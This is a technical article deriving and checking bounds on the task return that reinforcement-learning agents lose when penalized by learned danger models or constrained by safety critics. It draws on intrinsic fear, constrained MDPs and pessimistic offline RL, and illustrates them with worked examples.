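# Bounds on the task return lost when agents are penalized for predicted catastrophe

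## What return is lost, and compared with what

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the whole state and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

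To prevent rare disasters, designers often subtract a penalty from the agent's reward wherever a learned model predicts danger, or forbid actions that a second learned model rates as too risky. Both changes can make the agent worse at its task, and a bound on the lost return is a proved upper limit on how much worse. The problem extends beyond robots to language-model agents. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains tool-using language-model agents on a reward that scores both safety and helpfulness.

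### Totals and averages

The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets it as assuming that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and 10 when γ = 0.9. A loss of 5 is therefore 5% of the return when γ = 0.99 and 50% when γ = 0.9.

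Multiplying the total by 1 − γ removes this ambiguity, because it turns the sum into a weighted average of the rewards. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, define return this way:

η(π) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] when γ < 1

The task return of a policy π is the average η(π), computed from the task reward without any safety penalty. When γ = 1, η(π) is the long-run average reward per step. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does η(π).

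The discounted average and the long-run average are often close, but an irreversible catastrophe can drive them far apart. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) uses a lemma that limits the gap between their best achievable values to (1 − γ) times the "span", which measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run. With a span of 5 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 0.05. But the lemma assumes that the best long-run average is the same from every state, which an irreversible catastrophe makes false. An agent that earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps and then destroys itself, earning nothing more, has a discounted average above 0.9999 at γ = 0.99 but a long-run average of 0. Anyone judging a bound therefore needs to know which average it limits, especially since most leading algorithms optimize the discounted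 sum while their users report total or average reward, as *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out.

### Why the warning has to come early

A catastrophe state is one that the agent must not reach and that someone can recognize, at least after the fact. The obvious remedy is to give the agent a large negative reward for reaching such a state. One problem is that the agent seldom receives this reward, and *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes how such sparse rewards can make learning slow or unstable.

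Lipton and colleagues found a problem that gets worse as the agent improves. They studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the expected return of each action and learn from a buffer of stored experience. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the buffer. The network then loses what it had learned about the danger, and the policy drifts back toward it. In their toy game Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it steps off the top. A Q-network soon learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always walking uphill.

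Lipton and colleagues spread the penalty over a danger zone, the set of states from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. Their danger model, which they call a fear model, gives each state a probability of imminent catastrophe, and training subtracts λ times that probability from the reward signal, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The danger model learns from separate stores of dangerous and safe states, so the rare examples are not lost among the common ones. The danger zone also has to be wide enough for the agent to recover. In the failed runs on a pole-balancing task, the danger model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a fall, which was too late. Similarly, a recent driving system, *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), combines a large penalty at the moment of collision with a continuous signal beforehand, and the agent learned to drive safely even with the collision penalty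 set to zero.

A wide zone reduces task return, though, because it includes more steps on which nothing would have gone wrong. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to drive among other cars even though they are a potential danger.

The other common device is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the probability of eventual failure after a given action in a given state. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train one from a yes-or-no failure signal and deliberately bias its estimates upward to make it conservative. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate against a threshold. If the estimate is too high, the agent draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.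 Newer designs modify the action instead of redrawing it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a filter makes the smallest change needed to pass the critic's check.

### A penalty sets a price and a constraint sets a limit

Under a penalty, the agent maximizes one number, task return minus λ times predicted danger. It may enter the danger zone whenever the reward there is worth the price. A constraint instead divides policies into permitted and forbidden ones, and asks for the highest task return among those permitted:

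maximize η(π) subject to P(failure under π) ≤ χ

χ is the risk budget, the highest probability of failure per episode that the designers will accept. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives the usual general form, in which the limit applies to an expected sum of costs.

The two formulations can give different policies. A penalty coefficient fixes a trade-off, and the level of risk is a by-product of it (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien 2025, *Position*). Sometimes no coefficient gives the policy the designers want. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues 2021) shows this with an agent that moves between a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible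 at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It can solve the problem by flipping a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options.

Fixed rewards for being in each place don't reliably produce the same behavior. If a step in a region gives less reward than a step at the base, the agent returns to base at every chance and spends half its time in the regions, but the task requires two thirds. If a region gives more reward than the base, the agent stays there permanently. If the two regions give different rewards, the agent never visits the one that gives less. If all three places give the same reward, every policy gets the same return, so training doesn't favor the correct one.

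In practice, the distinction between penalties and constraints is less clear, because many algorithms enforce a constraint through a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. They raise λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is below the limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their policy this way, using the critic's estimate in place of the true risk. The target is still the limit χ, so it is natural to compare the resulting policy with the best one within that limit.

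### Three policies to compare with

Return loss is a difference between two task returns:

return loss = η(reference policy) − η(trained policy)

The trained policy is the policy produced by training with the penalty or constraint. There are three common choices for the reference policy.

The best policy of all has the highest task return with no regard to safety. Lipton and colleagues measure against it in their theorem on the cost of a danger penalty. The best safe policy has the highest task return among those that really meet the safety requirement. The best policy the critic accepts has the highest task return among those that meet the requirement according to the critic's estimates. If the critic never underestimates risk, every policy it accepts is safe, and the three references stand in descending order of return. The loss against the best policy of all then splits into three parts,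 none of them negative so long as the trained policy is itself one that the critic accepts:

- best of all minus best safe, which is the price of the safety requirement itself;
- best safe minus best accepted, which is the price of the critic's exaggeration;
- best accepted minus trained, which is the shortfall of the training.

A bound measured against the last reference limits only the last part of the lost return. It can be small and correct even when the critic exaggerates the risk of catastrophe so much that the agent loses most of its usefulness.

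Papers on learning under constraints often report a related quantity, regret, which adds up the shortfall over all the episodes of training. The algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) has regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks roughly as 1/√K. A low average over training does not by itself limit the loss of the policy deployed at the end.

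### A delivery agent

Suppose a delivery agent can follow one of three policies. The short route yields an average task return of 1.0 per step and spends 10% of its steps in the danger zone. The long route yields 0.8 and never enters the danger zone. Standing still yields 0 and also avoids the danger zone. The share of steps that a policy spends in the danger zone is its danger visitation, ε, so ε = 0.1 for the short route. A step in the danger zone makes a catastrophe possible, but ε does not measure how often one follows.

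If the designers define "safe" as never entering the danger zone, the best policy overall is the short route and the best safe policy is the long route. The third reference depends on the critic.

| What happens | Loss against best of all | Loss against best safe | Loss against best accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts the long route; the agent takes it | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic wrongly rejects the long route too; the agent stands still | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
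| Critic accepts the long route; training fails and the agent stands still | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, the agent delivers no parcels. Its loss is total when measured against one reference and zero against the other. Both figures are correct, but the zero means only that the agent did as well as it could given its critic.

The loss also depends on how safety is defined. If the designers tolerated the short route's risk, the short route would also be the best safe policy, and an agent on the long route would lose 0.2 against it instead of nothing. Loss can be negative. Under the stricter rule, an agent that takes the short route anyway has a loss of −0.2 against the best safe policy, because it gets more return than that policy by breaking the rule.

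A bound is vacuous when it is at least as large as the most return that could be lost. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 1.3 on the loss holds for every policy, including one picked at random, so it rules nothing out. The real loss may still be tiny.

Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the reference. The delivery agent can lose at most 1.0 relative to the short route, so a bound of 0.9 excludes standing still, but the same bound is vacuous relative to the long route, where the agent can lose at most 0.8. The bound's units also matter. A bound of 50 on total discounted return can be informative even when rewards are at most 1, because at γ = 0.99 it is equivalent to 0.5 per step, which excludes standing still if the reference is the short route.

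### A small return loss does not mean few catastrophes

If we tighten the bound to 0.15 on the return lost relative to the short route, the short route is the only one of the three policies that meets it. An agent that meets this tighter bound therefore spends a tenth of its steps in danger.

The same separation between return and safety appears in theory and in experiments. Liu and colleagues report that earlier algorithms for constrained problems had regret of order √K, and that their total constraint violation also grew as √K. Their own algorithm has regret of the same order but, with high probability, no constraint violation, provided that it starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. The order of the regret therefore does not show whether an agent violates its constraints. Bharadhwaj and colleagues likewise need separate theorems for the probability of failure and for return.

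On the Atari game Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe, their penalized agent scored clearly more than the ordinary one and died about as often. They suspect it had found a region of play where sacrificing lives for points raises the score. Better returns in the worst episodes do not guarantee fewer catastrophes either. In a simulated network-defense task, *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) reports a change of network design that improved returns in the worst episodes but led to more catastrophic episodes than two simpler designs. A version trained under a constraint had no catastrophic episodes in its evaluation runs, but its average return was lower.

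## Bounding the loss by the penalty a good policy would pay

Suppose a good policy would incur only a small total penalty for the steps it spends in danger. An agent trained to maximize reward minus penalties can't do much worse than that policy, because it could have followed the same policy and incurred the same small penalty. Lipton and colleagues prove a theorem based on this observation for their penalty method, which they call intrinsic fear.

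### How intrinsic fear changes the learning target

Let Q(s, a) be a deep Q-network's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Each stored experience consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) toward a target, where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from this target:

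r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here F(s′) is the danger model's output for the next state, and λ is the penalty size, or "fear factor". Lipton and colleagues' printed formula for the penalized target omits γ, but the discounted return needs it. If the step ends the episode, the target is r − λ. As written, this rule also penalizes the agent for finishing successfully, so in a task that can end well, this penalty should apply only to catastrophes.

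When an episode reaches a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into the danger buffer, and all earlier states go into the safe buffer. The fear radius sets how many states count as the last few. If the episode was shorter than the fear radius, all its states go into the danger buffer. After each step, training updates the Q-network and then the danger model. The danger model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0.

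The penalty starts at zero and grows to its full size over a preset number of steps, which made training more stable. The full size was 0.5 on the Atari games and 40 on Adventure Seeker, the game with the hill.

### The theorem and its proof

Assume for now that the danger model is exact, so that F is 1 in the danger zone and 0 everywhere else. The average penalty that a policy pays per step is then λ times its danger visitation:

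ε(π) = (1 − γ) · E[F(s₁) + γF(s₂) + γ²F(s₃) + …]

The sum begins with s₁, the state that the agent enters on its first step, because the penalty falls on the next state. When γ = 1, ε(π) is the long-run share of steps in the danger zone. Subtracting the average penalty from the task return gives the penalized return:

η_F(π) = η(π) − λε(π)

Let π* be the best policy of all and ε its danger visitation, and let π̃ be a policy with the highest possible penalized return. Theorem 1 of Lipton and colleagues states that, if task rewards lie between 0 and 1,

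η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The return loss of π̃ against the best policy of all is therefore at most λε. The proof has four steps:

1. Let π* act in the penalized environment. The penalty changes the rewards and leaves the dynamics alone, so π* visits the same states as often as before. Its penalized return is η(π*) − λε.
2. No policy has a higher penalized return than π̃, so η_F(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε.
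3. The task return of π̃ is its penalized return plus the penalties it paid. Writing ε̃ for its danger visitation, η(π̃) = η_F(π̃) + λε̃. Penalties are never negative, so η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃).
4. No policy has a higher task return than π*, so η(π*) ≥ η(π̃).

The proof holds for any dynamics, because it only compares policies within the same environment. It doesn't use the range of the rewards either, but that range determines how much return there is to lose. The bound becomes vacuous once λε reaches η(π*), which is at most 1.

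### Counting the new policy's own visits

The inequality in step 3 throws away the term λε̃. Keeping it gives a sharper bound, which Lipton and colleagues reach in their proof before they drop the last term:

η(π*) − η(π̃) ≤ λ(ε − ε̃)

The left side can't be negative, so ε̃ can't exceed ε. A policy that is optimal under an exact penalty therefore never spends a larger share of its steps in danger than the policy that is optimal without the penalty.

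The sharper form requires the true value of ε̃ or an underestimate. In their proof, Lipton and colleagues introduce ε̃ as an upper limit on the new policy's visits, but the step fails with an upper limit. For example, the delivery agent at λ = 3 chooses the long route, spends no steps in danger, and loses 0.2. An upper limit of 10% on its steps in danger is therefore correct, but using 0.1 for ε̃ gives a bound of 3 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0, which is below the actual loss.

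The extra term helps most where some danger is unavoidable, because a penalty that every policy incurs doesn't affect which policy scores highest. Suppose that every policy for driving a car through a city spends at least 30% of its steps in the danger zone, and that the best policy spends 35% there. At λ = 1 the simple bound is 0.35. Since ε̃ is at least 0.30, the sharper bound is at most 0.05.

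### Any policy can serve as the reference

Steps 1 to 3 never use the fact that π* is the best policy. They work for any policy π:

η(π̃) ≥ η(π) − λε(π)

So the trained policy earns at least the task return of π minus the penalty π would incur. If π never enters the danger zone, it incurs no penalty, and the trained policy earns at least as much task return as π, however large λ is. An exact penalty therefore can't reduce the agent's task return below that of the best policy that stays out of the danger zone.

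To limit the loss against the best policy of all, add the difference between that policy and π:

η(π*) − η(π̃) ≤ [η(π*) − η(π)] + λε(π)

The right side is a valid bound for every π, so one can try several policies and keep the smallest result. This makes the inequality usable even when the best policy is unknown, as it usually is, because one can often count the visits of a decent hand-written controller or an earlier version of the agent. The calculation still needs an upper limit on η(π*), and 1 works if no tighter limit is known.

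The inequality is most useful before training. After training, if we can measure the penalized return of the trained policy π̃, that value is a lower bound on its task return. No choice of π gives a higher bound, because π̃ maximizes penalized return.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which concerns taking patients off mechanical heart support, also compares its penalized policy with an arbitrary one. Its penalty can be negative in some states, which makes it a bonus there. Step 3 therefore no longer holds as written, and the proof needs an extra term for the largest total bonus a policy could collect.

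### The bounds for the delivery agent

The penalty lowers the short route's return to 1.0 − 0.1λ and leaves the long route at 0.8 and standing still at 0. The two routes tie at λ = 2. For smaller λ the agent takes the short route and loses no task return, and for larger λ it takes the long route and loses 0.2. Every loss and bound in the table is relative to the short route.

| λ | Agent takes | Real loss | λε | λ(ε − ε̃) | Bound using the long route as π |
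|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short route | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | either | 0 or 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 or 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | long route | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 40 | long route | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

The simple bound λε equals the real loss only at λ = 2, and only if the agent breaks the tie in favor of the long route. This case shows that, at these values of λ and ε, no bound that depends only on λ and ε can be smaller. From λ = 10 upward, λε is vacuous, even though the real loss stays at 0.2. The sharper form is no smaller at λ = 40, because the agent no longer visits the danger zone and there is nothing to subtract.

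The long route gives a bound of 0.2 at every λ, because its own shortfall is 0.2 and it incurs no penalty. The smaller of the two reference bounds is therefore 0.1λ up to λ = 2 and 0.2 beyond. Someone who knew only the short route would conclude that the agent might lose all its task return at λ = 40, but knowing one safe alternative is enough to rule that out.

### Steps, episodes and totals

For the proof to hold, ε must be the share of steps that the best policy spends in the danger zone. Lipton and colleagues describe it as the probability that the policy visits the zone, which is easy to misread as the chance of a visit during an episode. Suppose an agent crosses one dangerous road in every 1,000-step episode and takes 5 steps to cross it. It enters danger in every episode but spends only 0.5% of its steps there. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, the bound is 0.005, but using the per-episode chance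 as ε would give 1.

The same misreading can also make a bound too small. Suppose someone multiplies λ by the chance per episode to bound the total reward lost in an episode. For the road-crossing agent this gives λ, but the agent is penalized by λ on each of the 5 steps, so its total penalty is 5λ.

Discounting also changes the share of dangerous states, because earlier steps count for more. If the first ten states an agent enters are dangerous and the next 990 are safe, the undiscounted share is 1%. At γ = 0.99, the discounted share is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Using the undiscounted share would make the bound on lost discounted return almost ten times too small.

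The bound on the loss in total discounted return is λε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a bound of 0.1 per step becomes 10 out of a possible 100. Dividing the per-step bound by the total possible return would wrongly give a maximum loss of 0.1% instead of 10%.

### What the theorem assumes about training

Theorem 1 concerns a policy with the highest possible penalized return. Deep Q-learning comes with no guarantee of finding one. If training stops at a policy whose penalized return is δ below the highest, step 2 loses δ and the bound becomes

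λ(ε − ε̃) + δ

The theorem does not limit δ, and a large λ can make δ harder to keep small. The penalized reward on a single step can range from −λ to 1. At λ = 40, an error of 1% of that range is 0.41, a large part of the maximum possible task return. Mistakes in the danger model add another term, which a second theorem by Lipton and colleagues covers.

The bound is small only if good policies rarely enter the danger zone. Lipton and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a danger state, which requires prior knowledge that the optimal policy seldom goes there. The theorem therefore establishes that a penalty costs little task return when some good policy rarely enters the danger zone, but not that avoiding danger sacrifices little return in general.

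Some of their own examples fit this assumption badly. Their conclusion describes a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, but going slightly closer than the best shave is catastrophic. The robot's best policy would work close to the skin nearly all the time. If those positions count as dangerous, ε is near 1 and the bound is near λ.

Adventure Seeker may have the same problem, since the best policy presumably stays as high on the hill as the random noise in its movements allows. Each move covers about a hundredth of the hill, so a fear radius of 5 puts roughly the last twentieth in the danger zone. If the best policy spent even 2.5% of its steps there, a penalty of 40 would make λε equal to 1 and the bound vacuous. The penalized agent might still do well in such a game, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

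### The same inequality in offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't test actions for itself. An action that appears only once or twice in the data may have a high estimated value by luck, and an agent that relies on the estimate will choose it. Pessimistic methods subtract from each estimate a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. This penalty measures uncertainty rather than danger, but the analysis is nearly identical.

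Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the argument for a single decision. Each option has a true average reward and an estimate of it, and the error of the estimate is at most b, which differs between options. The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate minus b. Then

- the true reward of the best option is at most its estimate plus b, which is the same as its penalized estimate plus 2b;
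- the chosen option has a penalized estimate at least as high as the best option's;
- the true reward of the chosen option is at least its own penalized estimate.

Together these imply that the loss is at most 2b, where b is the best option's penalty. The factor is 2 because the best option's estimate may be too low by b before the penalty subtracts another b. Intrinsic fear with an exact danger model subtracts its penalty from the actual task reward, so the penalty enters its bound only once.

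Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to episodes of H steps. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. It estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest result. If Γ covers the estimation error in every state and for every action with probability at least 1 − ξ, then with that probability

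total return loss ≤ 2 · (expected sum of Γ along the path of the best policy)

Dividing the bound by H gives twice the average penalty per step that the best policy would incur. Uncertainty about states that the best policy never visits doesn't affect the bound, just as danger zones that the policy avoids don't affect λε.

Theorem 1 also follows from the decomposition that Jin and colleagues use in their proof. The "underestimate" at a state and action is the amount by which the learned value falls short of the true expected reward plus the learned value of the next state. They show that the loss of a learned policy equals the total underestimate along the best policy's path, minus the total along the learned policy's own path, plus a term for imperfect choice of actions. The last term is zero or negative if the agent always picks the action with the highest learned value. In offline learning,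 the underestimate lies between 0 and 2Γ. Under intrinsic fear with exact learning, it is the expected penalty for the next state. Averaging the first two terms over steps then gives λε and λε̃, and so the sharper bound λ(ε − ε̃).

Unlike a danger penalty, pessimism protects the task return itself, because without it the agent picks actions whose values it happens to overestimate. For linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to the uncertainty along the best policy's path. No similar result holds for a danger penalty, because an agent with λ = 0 avoids the loss by ignoring the danger.

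More data also reduces the penalty for ignorance. In the single-decision problem of Chen and colleagues, the penalty on the best option shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times that option appears in the records. For problems with many steps, their pessimistic method needs about SC/((1 − γ)³x²) records to reduce the total discounted loss to x, apart from constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, and C measures how poorly the records cover what the best policy does. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. But λε stays the same however long the agent trains, unless someone changes the penalty or the danger zone.

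In offline learning, too, any policy can serve as the reference. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains an agent inside a learned model of its environment and subtracts from the reward λ times an upper bound on the model's error. A policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its true return, and it falls short by at most twice the penalty. The trained policy's true return is therefore at least that of any policy π minus twice the penalty π would incur in the model.

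### A quadratic bound when the agent must stay near its starting policy

The newest refinement concerns agents that also pay for departing from a fixed starting policy, as language models usually do during fine-tuning. The training objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old ones. Let Z be the total penalty collected along one run, with discounting treated as a chance of 1 − γ that the run stops after each step. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves for any dynamics and any non-negative penalty that

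loss ≤ E*[Z] − Ẽ[Z] ≤ 2 · E*[min(Z²/β, Z)]

E* averages over runs of the policy that is optimal without the penalty, and Ẽ over runs of the policy that is optimal with it. The first inequality is the sharper bound again, written for totals. The second differs in kind because, when Z is small compared with β, the loss shrinks with the square of the penalty. Halving a small penalty then cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas λε would only halve. This happens because the KL term prevents sudden switches like the delivery agent's at λ = 2. A small penalty moves only a little probability from one action to another, and those actions are worth nearly the same once the KL term is included.

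This result bounds the loss in the regularized objective, which is reward minus a KL term, so it doesn't directly bound the loss in task return. For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions that earn 1 and 0, the starting policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. The optimal policy picks the better action 73.1% of the time. A penalty of 0.1 on that action lowers this to 71.1%. The regularized objective falls by only about 0.001, well within the quadratic bound of about 0.015, but the task reward falls by about 0.020, which exceeds the bound. The objective falls less because the new policy stays closer to the starting policy, so its smaller KL term offsets most of the lost reward.

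Liu also uses the inequality to work out how much data a pessimistic method needs. The constants are so large that, at the sample sizes in the paper's simulations, the resulting bounds on the loss exceed the loss from keeping the starting policy.

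## Allowing for mistakes in the danger model

The bounds so far assume an exact danger model F, which equals 1 in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere. A learned model F̂ makes two kinds of mistake. It can penalize a safe step (a false alarm) or fail to penalize a step in the danger zone (a missed danger).

Both are common. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, checked a learned safety critic on the steps that their trained simulated robots actually took. On the three tasks with any violations, the critic had accepted the action on 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation. Across five tasks, it rejected the action on 9.2% to 32.4% of the steps that no violation followed. (Their table lists missed dangers as "false positives", because it treats "safe" as the positive verdict.)

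Lipton and colleagues allow for mistakes in the danger model in a second theorem. Its proof has gaps, but a shorter argument gives a bound on task return that is much easier to check.

### What the second theorem limits

Let π̃ still be the policy with the highest penalized return under the exact model F, and let π̂ be its counterpart under the learned model F̂. Theorem 2 of Lipton and colleagues bounds how far the penalized return of π̂ can fall below that of π̃ when both are computed with F. Even when π̂ has the lower penalized return, it can have a higher task return than π̃.

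If the danger model misses every danger on the short route, the delivery agent at λ = 3 takes that route instead of the long one it would take with an exact model. Its task return rises by 0.2 to 1.0, but its return under the correct penalty falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The loss by the theorem's measure is this drop of 0.1.

Combining the two theorems gives a lower bound on task return. If the penalized return of π̂ is within g of that of π̃, then the task return of π̂ is at least η(π*) − λε − g, so its loss relative to the best policy overall is at most λε + g. This bound is informative only if g is well below 1.

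Lipton and colleagues also average the shortfall over the states that π̂ visits, whereas return loss is measured from the starting state. This average can be tiny even when the agent loses all the return it could have earned. For example, if its first action leads to states where no policy can earn anything, almost every state it visits has a shortfall of zero. With discounted visits, the shortfall from the start can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the average, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. Measuring from the starting state throughout avoids this problem, and the core of the proof still holds.

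### The core of the proof

Write η_F and η_F̂ for penalized return under the exact and the learned model. The shortfall splits into three differences:

η_F(π̃) − η_F(π̂) = [η_F(π̃) − η_F̂(π̃)] + [η_F̂(π̃) − η_F̂(π̂)] + [η_F̂(π̂) − η_F(π̂)]

The middle difference is zero or negative, because π̂ is the best policy under F̂. Each of the other two compares a policy with itself under two penalties. The task rewards cancel, which leaves λ times the average disagreement between the two models along that policy's path. If err(π) is the share of steps on which F̂ and F disagree when the agent follows π, then

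shortfall ≤ λ · [err(π̃) + err(π̂)]

Lipton and colleagues replace the sum with twice the larger term. They then use a theorem about classifiers to limit the error share to

E = 3200 · (d + ln(1/ξ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − ξ. N is the number of labeled states and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the danger model is. They lose the factor of 2 along the way, so the constant in the final bound should be 6,400.

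### Why a shorter planning discount doesn't help

The theorem also lets the agent train with a discount factor γ_plan smaller than the task's own γ. With w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan), the bound in the theorem and its proof becomes

w · λE + (1 − w)

The idea comes from *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), which studied agents that plan with transition probabilities estimated from data. The paper proved that the number of policies that can be optimal for given rewards grows with the discount factor. When the discount factor is zero, there is only one such policy, barring ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward. A lower discount factor therefore leaves fewer policies to choose from and less room for overfitting. In experiments on random ten-state problems with a true discount factor of 0.99, agents with little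 data did best when they planned with a lower one.

In Theorem 2, however, the bound is a weighted average of λE and 1, with weight w on λE. If λE is below 1, the best choice is w = 1, which means keeping the discount factor unchanged. If λE is above 1, no choice of γ_plan brings the bound below 1. The appendix to Lipton and colleagues' paper likewise recommends γ_plan = γ when the error term is small. With γ = 0.99 and γ_plan = 0.9, the bound is at least 0.9 even for a perfect danger model. Lowering the discount factor helped more in Jiang and colleagues' setting because errors in transition probabilities compound. Their bound on the effect of those errors contains 1/(1 − γ_plan)², while errors in a penalty only add up from step to step.

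The step with γ_plan also assumes that rewards are never negative, so that looking further ahead can only add value. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption, but subtracting a penalty of 40 from a reward of at most 1 violates it. Adding λ to every reward repairs the proof without changing which policy is best. Rewards then go up to 1 + λ, so the term 1 − w must be multiplied by 1 + λ. In the example with γ_plan = 0.9, that term alone grows from 0.9 to 36.9. The rest of this section uses γ_plan = γ, which removes the term.

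### Counting the labeled states

The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no rules, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the family can shatter. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points, some rule in the family produces those labels.

In Adventure Seeker, the game on the hill, one family of rules has the form "every position above height h is dangerous". These rules shatter any single point, since h can be above or below it. They can't shatter two points, because no value of h makes the lower one dangerous and the higher one safe. The VC dimension is therefore 1. A more flexible family needs more data, because it can fit all the training labels and still be wrong elsewhere.

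For Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units. With one input, the position, and one output, such a danger model has 385 weights, counting biases. As an illustration, let 385 stand in for the VC dimension, with λ = 40 and 95% confidence. The bound is then

40 × 3,200 × (385 + 3) / N

The bound falls below 1 only after about 50 million labeled states, or 100 million once the missing factor of 2 is included. The danger model would need ten times as many to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1.

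The number of weights is only a rough substitute for the VC dimension. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), the VC dimension of such networks can grow like the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. It can also be much smaller than the number of weights when the network has a single input. If the hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero up to some point and a straight line after it, the network's output consists of at most 129 straight pieces. Each piece crosses the decision threshold at most once, so the network can't shatter more than 130 points. That reduces the 50 million to 17 million. Even the simple height rule, with a VC dimension of 1, would need about half a million.

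Most of the 50 million comes from the constant. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, which Lipton and colleagues cite for their error bound, has a constant of 1,800 with ln(18/ξ) in place of ln(1/ξ). His result also concerns a special learner, a majority vote among many classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. For a single classifier that makes no mistakes on its training data, Hanneke quotes an older result:

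error ≤ (2/N) · [d · log₂(2eN/d) + log₂(2/ξ)]

The extra logarithm makes this older bound worse when N is astronomically large, but at realistic sizes the bound is far smaller. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts that methods that minimize training error can't avoid the logarithm in general. In the same example, λ times the error falls below 1 at about 380,000 labeled states, or about 830,000 with the factor of 2.

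Both results assume that some rule in the family labels every state correctly. The labels for intrinsic fear don't meet this condition. If the agent enters the danger zone and escapes, the states it passed through go into the safe buffer with label 0, and the same states can appear in the danger buffer after another episode. With noisy labels, the worst-case guarantee improves only as 1/√N, and the error approaches that of the best rule in the family instead of zero. At λ = 40, a remaining error of 2.5% makes λ times the error equal to 1, however much data there is.

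### The model has to be right where the policies go

The inequality for the shortfall requires F̂ to be accurate along the paths of both π̃ and π̂. Lipton and colleagues' proof takes the larger of the two policies' errors, but it applies the classifier theorem only to the states that π̂ visits, so it does not bound the error along the paths of π̃.

Because of this gap, the agent can lose all of its task return even when err(π̂) is zero. Suppose the danger model flags every step on which the delivery agent moves, and λ = 3. The short route now has a penalized return of −2, the long route −2.2, and standing still 0. The agent therefore stands still, and the danger model is right about every state the agent visits, so err(π̂) = 0. But the agent loses 0.8 in task return compared with π̃, which takes the long route. More data from this agent won't correct the model, because the agent never moves.

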